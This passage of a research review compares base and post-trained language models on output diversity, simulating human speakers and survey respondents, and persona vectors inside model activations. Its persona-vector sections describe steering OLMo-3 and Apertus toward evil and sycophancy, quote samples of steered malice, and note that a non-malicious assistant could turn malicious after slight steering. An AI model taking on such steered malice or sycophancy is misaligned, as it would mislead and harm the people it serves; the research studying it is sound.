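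Stories have no correct answers, so they can't be separated this way. But a language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so here too some of the base model's range may be broken or aimless text that nobody would want in a study of characters. Scoring only the continuations that are coherent and stay in the story would give a fairer comparison.

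### Hidden or lost?

All these comparisons measure variety across separate answers. An instruct model might still produce the missing answers if asked differently.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, make the best-known case for this. They prompt the model for five responses at once, each with a probability, sampled from the full distribution. They reason that an instruct model asked for a joke about coffee gives its most likely joke, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most likely answer is already a varied set.

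They also offer an explanation of how the range shrinks. People tend to like familiar text, so the ratings used in preference training reward an answer partly for being typical. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality, r, plus α times its log-probability under the base model. (This α is unrelated to the one in the test by Jang and colleagues.) Preference training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then

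p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. If the base model produces one of two equally good jokes four times as often as the other, the trained model produces it 16 times as often when γ = 2 and 64 times as often when γ = 3.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B base to calculate the likelihood of each reply in 6,874 pairs that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters found the likelier replies more helpful (α = 0.57), and a second base model gave a similar result. This is one of the few published uses of the 405B base, and it required the model's probabilities rather than its text.

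Typicality probably doesn't fully explain the lost diversity. If post-training only raised probabilities to the power γ, sampling at temperature γ would restore the base model's odds between equally good answers. In West and Potts' number test, higher temperatures didn't restore them. Tulu-SFT was also less varied than its base model, even though it had no preference training. Zhang and colleagues present typicality as one cause alongside others already known.

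The Verbalized Sampling prompt recovers some of the lost diversity. On a poem-writing task with a 70B Tulu model, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score with the ordinary prompt was 10.8%, less than a quarter of the base model's. With Verbalized Sampling, the model kept about two thirds (66.8%) of the base model's score. The model therefore still had much of its original range after DPO, but perhaps a third was either lost or not recoverable with this prompt.

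A diversity score can't show that the recovered poems are the ones the base model would have written, since two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common. Better evidence comes from a simpler task, in which Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a public pretraining corpus. When models were asked directly for a state, they kept answering California and Texas.

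The probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for may contribute little to diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On one set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers within its first 100 when asked for a plain list, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

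Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between describing and sampling. With eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one draw at a time, its average error was at least 0.43. When they asked it to list examples or give the probabilities, the error fell to 0.03. The prompt had already stated the distribution, so describing it was mostly repetition. But describing also produced less error than sampling on real opinion surveys (0.22 versus 0.46), where the model had to supply the distribution itself.

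Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the collapse on their own, because switching off the reasoning model's hidden reasoning restored almost no diversity. They didn't test prompts that ask for several answers, so their conclusion is too broad for the experiment. Still, *PRISM* (October 2026), a paper on a new method for more varied sampling, notes that existing methods rarely let users control a model's diversity on demand.

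### When a researcher still needs the base model

An instruct model can produce twenty different villains for a story when asked for a list. Measuring how often a model writes a villain who repents requires separate draws, because the items in a list depend on each other, just like the random numbers that the instruct models wrote in one reply. If the first villain repents, the model may avoid writing another who does, and the share of repentant villains then partly reflects how the model varies a list.

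The stated probabilities don't settle the question either, because they are the Assistant's estimates. If an instruct model gives a figure of 10% for the share of villains who repent, researchers would have to check it against a few hundred continuations from the base model. Zhang and colleagues could report that their prompt recovered two thirds of the diversity only because they had the base model to compare with.

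Requesting several candidates at once is also harder for long texts. Five long interviews with the same persona don't fit into one reply as easily as five jokes, and Zhang and colleagues report that quality falls when a single request asks for too many candidates. In simulated conversations, they partly avoided this problem by generating several candidate replies at every turn and choosing one, which multiplies the text the model has to write.

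Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, a remedy for lost diversity that uses the base model to guide the instruct model's choice of words. It usually made stories more varied, and their quality stayed the same or improved. The method could suit researchers who want characters that follow instructions but are less alike, provided the developer has released both models.

Even in a matched comparison, the base model is an imperfect standard for how varied a model's output can be. The Llama base models already favored the number 7, and OLMo 3's base model had been through mid-training, which may have narrowed the range of its output.

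## Simulating people with open base models

Researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, participants in psychology experiments, and users in chatbot tests. Most prompt an instruct model to play the person. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this is the wrong kind of model, because a base model is already a mixture of human speakers and post-training moves it away from that mixture.

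### A mixture over speakers

Kang and colleagues describe what a person says next in a conversation with an integral:

p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) · p*(z | c) dz

- c is the conversation so far, and u is the speaker's next utterance.
- z is the speaker's hidden state, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The training data don't record it.
- p*(z | c) is the probability of each state, given the conversation.
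- p*(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u.

The asterisk marks the true distribution for people, as opposed to a model's estimate. The formula is the earlier weighted average, but over values of z rather than authors, since the same person has different values of z in a good mood and in a bad mood.

Optimizing the pretraining objective given earlier also minimizes how far the model's probability distribution is from the corpus's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With enough data and training, the model's distribution should therefore approach the corpus's. Kang and colleagues call a model that comes close to the human distribution a persona mixture model.

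The inference from the corpus to people is the weak step because it assumes that the corpus represents people fairly. The web overrepresents people who write a lot online. Some recent corpora also contain trillions of tokens of model-written text, so base models trained on them learn to imitate chatbots as well as people.

The integral also shows why a few demographic traits don't identify one person. A prompt that gives a sex, one of six age bands, one of four regions and one of four levels of education narrows p(z | c) to one of 2 × 6 × 4 × 4 = 192 groups, and each run draws a person from that group. If the groups were equally large, each would contain about 1.4 million of the roughly 260 million American adults.

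A simulated woman who mentions two brothers in one run may be an only child in the next. Kang and colleagues see this as sampling two people who fit the same description, not as an error. An experimenter who wants to keep the brothers has to add them to the prompt, since only the prompt carries over between runs. A long life story narrows the range of people who fit much further, to approximately one person.

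They argue that in an instruct model the personality part of z hardly depends on c any more, so the model answers in much the same voice whatever the conversation suggests about the speaker.

### Perplexity and MAUVE

To test the claim, Kang and colleagues cut real conversations off just before a person's turn and had models write that turn. They used seven matched pairs: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, and Qwen3 at 8B and 14B. The conversations came from five English collections:

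- Reddit threads
- WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, which are logs of people talking to chatbots
- MultiWOZ, in which people arrange things like restaurant bookings in Cambridge
- DialOp, in which one person helps another plan a day out

Each collection supplied between 306 and 1,024 contexts, and each model wrote eight continuations per context. The base models got a plain transcript that ended with the speaker's label. The instruct models also got an instruction to continue as the user, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of that instruction.

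The first measure is perplexity, which says how much a text surprises a model. For a reply of T tokens y₁ … y_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Kang and colleagues reason that a good model of human speakers should have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own, because both would come from the same distribution.

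Their second measure, MAUVE, compares a pile of human replies with a pile of model replies. A program turns every reply into a vector that represents its meaning and sorts the vectors into clusters. This gives the share of human replies (P) and of model replies (Q) in each cluster. The program then compares both with blends of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. KL(P‖R_λ) is large when people say things that the model doesn't, and KL(Q‖R_λ) is large when the model says things that people don't. With a fixed scaling constant s, every λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

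( exp(−s · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−s · KL(P‖R_λ)) )

MAUVE is the area under that curve. A score of 1 means the two piles are statistically indistinguishable. A model that writes only one safe kind of human reply can't score 1, because it would miss the other kinds.

The full results cover every pair except Mistral 7B. These are the Reddit figures, with the base model first and the post-trained model second:

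| Pair | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on the model's own replies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2, 23.2 | 19.3, 6.9 | 0.97, 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7, 13.4 | 17.2, 10.4 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7, 36.8 | 17.9, 2.9 | 0.96, 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9, 32.2 | 16.5, 2.8 | 0.97, 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5, 129.9 | 23.3, 3.8 | 0.96, 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3, 86.0 | 21.2, 3.3 | 0.96, 0.78 |

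In all six pairs, the base model assigned human replies a higher probability than the post-trained model did. The same holds in the other four collections, and this consistency across thirty comparisons is the best evidence in the paper.

The claim that base models assign about the same perplexity to human text and their own text has weaker support. On Reddit, their own replies had the higher perplexity in every pair, and on WildChat, Mistral's base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on human replies and 9.0 on its own. On Reddit, the two perplexities were closer for Mistral's instruct model than for its base model. One possible reason is that the pretraining data included some of these conversations, which would make the human replies artificially predictable.

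Instruct models compare best with base models in conversations with a definite task. On MultiWOZ, Qwen2.5's instruct models got slightly higher MAUVE scores than their base models, at 7B (0.72 against 0.71) and at 14B (0.75 against 0.71). They also came closer to people in how often they gave information, made requests or said thanks. On this measure, the 14B instruct model had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.119 (0 means identical distributions), against 0.175 for the base model. Over sequences of three turns, the two were almost level (0.321 and 0.325). A person booking a table has a limited range of things to say, so a model with a narrow range of outputs loses less there.

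The choice of model family matters too. On both sets of chatbot logs, the post-trained Qwen3 14B had a higher MAUVE score than the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

When simulating users, instruct models tend to state too many preferences at once. In one example from DialOp, the user has a private list of ten wishes for the day, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other person opens by asking how the user is. The real user answered that they were alright, and the base model wrote nearly the same thing. The instruct model wrote that it was in town for the day, wanted recommendations, and would prefer COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, an annotating model found 2.8 to 6.6 stated preferences per message from instruct models, about 1 from base models and 0.9 from people.

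### Tandem models

Base models sometimes write replies that don't belong in the conversation or that drift from what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues address this with a tandem model, in which the base model writes N candidate replies and an instruct model picks one. The instruct model has to copy its choice exactly, so it can't rewrite the reply in its own style.

Take a MultiWOZ user who has just booked a table for eight and still wants to visit a college. Suppose the base model offers three candidates (invented here):

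1. "Great, thanks, that's everything."
2. "Your booking is confirmed, can I help with anything else?"
3. "ok and are there any colleges to see in town"

The first leaves out the college, and the second is written from the booking service's side. The selector picks the third and keeps its lower case and missing question mark. When given this conversation directly, Mistral's instruct model asked whether the restaurant could accommodate large groups, although the restaurant had already taken the booking for eight.

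The selector's rule strongly affects which kinds of reply it returns. Suppose 60% of the base model's replies are polite and usable, 20% are curt and usable, and 20% are unusable. A selector that takes the first usable reply returns a curt one 25% of the time, matching their share of the model's usable replies. A selector that compares eight candidates and prefers polite ones returns a curt reply only if none of the eight is polite, which happens about once in 1,500 tries. Kang and colleagues tried both kinds of rule. One version of their selector takes the first candidate that meets every criterion, and the other plans the user's next move and then scores all the candidates.

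With Mistral Small 24B as the speaker and the post-trained Qwen3 14B as the selector, MAUVE on MultiWOZ rose from 0.67 to 0.87. The distance from people's mix of informing, requesting and thanking fell from 0.181 to 0.088, which was better than any single model's. But with the same selector and Qwen3 14B's base model as the speaker, MAUVE on MultiWOZ fell from 0.71 to 0.40. On Reddit, where the base models were already near the ceiling, both pairs scored a little lower than their speakers alone.

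Selection also reduces variety. Kang and colleagues use the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct replies a set of eight contains. On MultiWOZ, the score was 5.1 for Mistral's base model and 3.9 for both the tandem and Mistral's instruct model. They describe tandems as the best overall on accuracy and diversity, but on MultiWOZ the tandem gained accuracy while losing nearly all of the base model's advantage in diversity.

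### Training a base model to be the user

A researcher can also train a base model to play users instead of filtering its replies. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, training on the user's turns rather than the assistant's in 343,951 WildChat conversations. They call the resulting models user language models. Such a model reads a general statement of what the user wants, such as recommendations for places to see in Algeria, and the conversation so far. It then writes either the next user message or a special marker that ends the conversation.

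They trained each model twice, once from a Llama base checkpoint and once from the matching instruct checkpoint. These are the results for the 8B models on conversations outside the training set, in percent:

| Measure | From base | From instruct | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness, as rated by an AI-text detector | 80.2 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Word overlap with the stated intent (lower is better) | 2.7 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
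| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1) | 63.5 | 57.0 | |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0 | 95.5 | |
| Keeping to the original intent | 94.7 | 97.8 | |

Low word overlap means the simulated user rephrases the intent and splits it over several messages. F1 combines the share of the model's endings that were right with the share of real endings it found. To test whether the simulated user kept to its role, the assistant claimed not to know the answer to a quiz question and asked the user for it. The user failed if it started answering. In the last test, the assistant suggested a different topic.

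The base checkpoint clearly imitated users better on the first three measures, and the two were about equal on role. The instruct checkpoint kept to the intent slightly better, at both 1B and 8B. This experiment isolates the effect of the starting checkpoint better than Kang and colleagues' does, because both versions learned the same task from the same conversations. The instruct checkpoint still showed habits from its earlier assistant training after about a million training examples.

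Before any of this training, though, the base models looked worse than the instruct models. Naous and colleagues found that, without being given users' intent, Llama 3 8B's base model had a perplexity of 98.3 on their WildChat messages, compared with 26.2 for the instruct model. On the same collection, Kang and colleagues found 4.3 for the Llama 3.1 base model and 5.3 for the instruct model. The most likely explanation is formatting, since perplexity depends on the prompt as well as the model. Kang and colleagues wrote the conversations out as plain text and skipped the opening messages, while Naous and colleagues seem to have used Llama's chat markers, which a base model may have rarely seen in training.

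Naous and colleagues then had the simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o's success rate was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with the 8B user model. They regard the lower figure as more realistic. Most of the drop came from mathematics, where the score fell from 85% to 46%, while in programming it fell from 70% to 63%. Every piece of information in the mathematics problems was necessary, but the 8B model revealed only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. Many of the failures may therefore have come from problems that nobody could have solved from what the user said. The researchers also discarded any message from the user model longer than 25 words. Real users leave things out too, but without testing them on the same problems, it's hard to know whether they leave out that much.

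### Survey respondents with life stories

Survey research needs a simulated population that gives the same answers as the real one. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, tried to build one out of life stories, using the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Their method has four steps:

1. A base model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" many times at a temperature of 1. Moon and colleagues published about 10,000 of the resulting backstories. In one of them, a person in their sixties remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.
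2. The model reads each backstory and answers questions about the narrator's age, sex and so on. It answers several times, because a story may leave these things open.
3. A program matches each real respondent to a backstory. The score of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has the respondent's traits. If the narrator gives the right age band 80% of the time, the right sex 90% and the right region 50%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.
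4. The model reads the backstory and the respondent's demographic traits, then takes the survey.

Moon and colleagues say that instruct models are completely unsuitable for the first step, because they write short, vague and evasive stories.

They tested the method on six to eight questions from each of three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. These are the distances for Llama 3 70B. For the backstories, they come from the matching rule that may use one story for several respondents:

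| Survey topic | Short biography | List of traits as questions and answers | Backstory | Two random halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

The backstories did best on all three surveys, but they closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between the better of the two older methods and a perfect simulation. A perfect simulation would be about as far from the real sample as one half of that sample is from the other (last column). With Mixtral, a plain biography beat the matched backstories on two of the three surveys.

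The improvements reported in the abstract, 18% in matching answers and 27% in consistency, come from comparing carefully matched backstories with randomly matched ones. They show that careful matching is worth doing, but the advantage over older methods was smaller. The simulation was better for respondents under 50 (0.200) than for those over 65 (0.303; lower scores mean a closer match).

Later work has mostly made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single request with an interview of many questions and added an automated review of the answers. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used the same procedure to create Democratic and Republican participants, with a second model rejecting weak answers. This second model works roughly like the selector in a tandem model, so it too may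 select for tidy, articulate people. *Anamnesis* (2026) turned the approach into an open-source platform that generates backstories, balances their demographics and runs a survey on them.

### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions and what the participant saw and chose. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than both Llama and specialized cognitive models in almost every experiment. The 2025 journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presents Centaur as a step toward a single theory of the mind.

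*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces people's behavior must share the mechanisms behind it. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether Centaur behaves like a participant when it has to make all the choices itself.

Predicting the next choice is much easier than that. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left one pays more at first, the right one pays more from round 51, and the participant switches once, after round 54. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, even though a program that plays by this rule never switches.

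Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind. It predicted individual choices better than Llama 3.1 70B. When each model played alone, Centaur adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all, while Llama came closer to the expected pattern. In a second task, Centaur didn't show people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left. In a card-sorting test from outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of the current one.

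In the first result, the choices to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people, and according to the supplement, the Llama models were instruct versions, although the main text calls them base models. So the result doesn't show that an untuned base model simulates participants better than Centaur. Centaur's failure on the second task is more serious because that task used human data and was in its training set.

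*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more optimistic. AI agents ran fifty experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The resulting theories of how people choose were also tested in ten experiments with real people. The paper concludes that theories from simulated data can generalize to humans. A simulator with known faults may still be good enough to suggest theories, if they are then tested on people.

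*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind Centaur, compares many more models. It collects 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in a dataset called Psych-201 and measures how much probability each model assigned to those responses. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence can't be the only reason the post-trained models did worse, because their top choices also matched the participants' choices less often, and overconfidence wouldn't change which choice a model rates as most likely.

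Centaur is also a post-trained model by the usual definition, and it gained 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't trained on. Training on human choices made it more human-like, so when post-training makes a model less human-like, the cause is probably the goal of that training.

### Populations and individuals

Most of these studies compare groups, and a model can match a group very well without simulating anyone in it. MAUVE, for example, is computed from the replies alone, without the conversations they belong to, so real human replies assigned to the wrong conversations would still get a perfect score.

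Surveys have the same problem. Suppose half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that answers each question by a coin toss matches the totals for both, but half of its simulated respondents combine a yes and a no, which nobody in the population does. Moon and colleagues checked for this by comparing the correlations between answers. With Llama and backstories, the simulated correlations differed from the real ones 2.3 to 2.6 times as much as those in two halves of the real sample differed from each other, so some of the structure of real people's opinions was missing even where the totals looked reasonable.

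Kang and colleagues report the opposite distortion. On personality questionnaires, simulated people's traits are more strongly correlated with each other than real people's are. Simulated people also know too much, because it is hard for a base model trained on Wikipedia to simulate someone who hasn't read it. And the training data contain what people said they did or would do, which often differs from what they did.

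Psych-201 has the most direct test of how well models predict individuals. Binz and colleagues put each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, when available, before the transcript. This changed the prediction of that participant's choices by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations for both base and instruct models. It made no real difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

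This is evidence against short profiles, but it doesn't settle the case for backstories, because Kang and colleagues say a list of traits can't identify a person. The model could also read the participant's earlier choices in the session, which may predict the next choice better than the participant's nationality does.

A fairer test of backstories would use real people who have told their life stories and answered a long questionnaire. The model would be given one person's story and half of their answers, and would predict the rest. It would then predict the same answers again, with the story replaced by that of someone else of the same age, sex, region and education. If the predictions were equally good with the wrong story, the model would have learned from the story only which group to imitate.

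## Persona directions inside open base models

A researcher who only samples text from a model has to guess how the model represents the person speaking. Suppose a base model writes a cruel landlord and a cruel schoolteacher equally well. It may use one representation of cruelty for both, or it may have learned the two kinds of character separately, and the text could look the same either way. With the weights, a researcher can search the model for a shared representation and test whether the text depends on it.

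### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 405B, it holds 16,384 numbers per token, so each token's activation is a point in a 16,384-dimensional space.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how researchers usually interpret such points. Meaningful properties, called features, correspond to directions in the space. The further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the model represents that feature. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays," for example, it combines the features for the two names into one for the athlete and retrieves a feature for playing basketball, which makes "basketball" a likely next token.

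If personality traits correspond to directions in a model's activations, a researcher can track a trait at each token by measuring how far the activation lies along that trait's direction. But this only shows a correlation. A direction that separates villains from other speakers might track malice, or it might only track threatening words. To test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, a researcher can shift the activations along it while the model writes and check whether an ordinary character turns malicious.

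### Building and using a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for instruct models in 2025, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to base models. For each trait and its opposite, they combined the third-person descriptions of Alex mentioned earlier with 20 situations for the model to continue. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

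They then averaged the model's activations at one layer over the generated tokens of the texts they had kept. The persona vector v is the average for texts with the trait minus the average for texts with the opposite:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

To steer a model, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at that layer whenever the model generates a token:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so v / ‖v‖ has length 1 and gives only the direction. The scalar μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. Activations change a lot in length over pretraining, so multiplying by μ lets the researchers compare the effect of the same c across checkpoints.

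Imagine a layer with only two numbers, and suppose the judge accepts two evil continuations and two decent ones:

- The evil texts have average activations of (3, 6) and (5, 4), so h̄⁺ = (4, 5).
- The decent texts have (0, 2) and (2, 0), so h̄⁻ = (1, 1).
- The persona vector is v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8).

Now the model continues a neutral sentence, and the model's activation is (2, 1). Its position along the evil direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same calculation gives 6.4 for the average evil text and 1.4 for the average decent one, so this sentence is close to the decent end.

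If μ = 4 and c = 0.5, steering adds 0.5 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The activation becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its position along the evil direction rises from 2.0 to 4.0. Its position along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at −1.0, so whatever the model represents along that direction doesn't change. The later layers then use the new activation.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used c = 0.5 for three of their four traits in OLMo-3, so the vector they added was half as long as a typical activation. That is a large change, and larger ones can make the text less coherent.

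### Four traits across 17 checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The checkpoints range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, with most from early in training. They steered each checkpoint with the vectors from its own text, on 20 new, neutral situations. The steering effect is a judge's average score for the trait with steering minus the average without it.

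The first vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The evil vector had close to its full effect almost from the start, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end. The method needs coherent text that shows the trait, so it can't detect representations that form before the model can write such text.

The directions for these traits were present in the base model trillions of tokens before mid-training, so the instruction data that developers add at that stage can't have created them. Chatbot text on the web could still have influenced them.

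Samples from a checkpoint at 21 billion tokens illustrate these scores. Given the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business," the unsteered model wrote that Alex would produce many things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and the judge gave this 89.5 for evil. With the humor vector, a question about how refrigerators work led to a confused exchange about whether something was a freezer or an icebox, which scored 39.6.

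One of the sycophancy samples is less convincing. Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. In the steered continuation, someone tells Alex that it was an improvement, and his clients love him. The judge scored this 79.2 for sycophancy, although Alex doesn't flatter anyone. At this stage, the vector may partly represent approval in general.

The researchers also steered with random directions, and with vectors from the same texts after randomly swapping the evil and decent labels, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls, so the direction matters.

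### How much the direction changes

The usual way to compare two vectors is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 15 / 25 = 0.6.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.3 between the earliest vectors and the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The match is still loose, since a push of length 1 along the early vector moves the activation only 0.3 along the final one and mostly in other directions. The vectors changed most during early pretraining and had settled by the end.

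The texts used to derive the vectors also changed. As training began, more of the evil texts showed evil done for pleasure, and fewer of the sycophantic texts avoided a problem. A vector with the same name therefore represents a somewhat different mix of behavior at different checkpoints.

The vector also depends on the kind of text it comes from. For evil, the researchers built three vectors from the final base model, using the descriptions, sample dialogues and sample stories described earlier. All three pairs had similarities below 0.5. The table gives their steering effects, in points on the judge's scale:

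| Vector taken from | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogues | Effect on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Each vector worked on all three kinds of text, though the effect of the dialogue vector on stories could be chance. The kind of text being written mattered more than the source of the vector, and all three vectors worked best on dialogues. So the base model seems to have several overlapping directions that make its characters more evil, and "the evil vector" reported in a paper is one of them. The choice of vector also affects what kind of evil the model writes, since steering with the dialogue vector rarely produced sadism.

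Language models did all of the scoring, and the choice of judge affects the measured size of the effects more than it affects the vectors. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the evil trait with a DeepSeek judge, they got nearly the same vectors. But DeepSeek gave dialogues steered with the dialogue vector an average score of 47.8, compared with about 20 from GPT-4.1-mini. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time about which of two texts showed more of a trait, but they saw only easy pairs, in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70.

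The judge also filters the texts used to build a vector, so the vector is biased toward what the judge labels as evil. Several of the printed samples are cartoonish, with Alex killing his rivals or raising an army to take over the world economy. Quiet, plausible malice might not pass the filter, and the vector would then represent it poorly.

### The same vectors after post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used the vectors from the base checkpoints to steer the versions of OLMo-3 released after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Even vectors from early checkpoints worked on the finished instruct model, and those from later checkpoints generally worked better.

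In this model, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect only for impoliteness, probably because the sample replies in its training data are polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell during preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly more.

The evil vectors worked even better after supervised fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from an instruct model. That could explain the improvement when they steered each model with its own vector, but not the improvement when all the vectors came from the base model. Perhaps a fine-tuned model answers questions more directly, which gives a steered trait more chance to show.

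These experiments measure how strongly a model responds to steering, not how often it shows the trait on its own. A model might respond weakly to the evil vector and still write evil characters when asked. An assistant that is never malicious on its own could also become malicious after a little steering.

### Where Apertus differed

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with a different tokenizer and different training data, and the main findings held. The vectors worked at the earliest available Apertus checkpoint, which is consistent with their forming early. But that checkpoint comes 210 billion tokens into pretraining, or 1.4% of the total, so nobody can check whether the vectors would have worked at 0.22%.

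The main exception is the transfer of the evil vector. Most vectors from the base model worked on the Apertus instruct model and were suppressed less than in OLMo-3. But evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens, out of the 15 trillion Apertus trained on, had almost no effect on it. For this trait, early pretraining did not fix a direction that survived later training.

The lower suppression of the other traits is hard to interpret because the researchers chose new steering strengths for the instruct model. They raised the strength, c, from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness and from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy. Since they steered almost five times as strongly for impoliteness, a large effect doesn't show that post-training didn't suppress it. The result for evil is more reliable because they applied the early and late vectors to the same model at the same strength.

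Apertus also differed in its sycophantic texts, where avoiding the problem didn't become rarer during pretraining. Its vectors moved less overall, which is unsurprising because they were first measured much later.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied how whole characters relate to each other, which separate vectors for evil and humor don't show. They used the 275 roles mentioned earlier, which include an engineer, a bard, a ghost and a hive. For each role, three instruct models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per model. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the answering model fully played the role or still identified as an AI while showing some of the role's attributes. A role vector is the average activation over the answers in one of these groups.

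They then used principal component analysis (PCA) on the role vectors. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If most of the variation lies along a few of these directions, called components, a short list of numbers describes each role fairly well.

Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, so a few numbers describe a role in Gemma quite well. In ordinary chat replies, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest presumably reflects the topic and wording.

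The first component runs from fantastical or unconventional roles, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant. A role's loading on a component is the cosine similarity between the role's vector and the component. Loadings on the first component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of the three models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), so the models place the roles in much the same order. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (correlation 0.89) but different in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, it runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs.

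Each model's default assistant was near one end of the first component and somewhere in the middle of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. The axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

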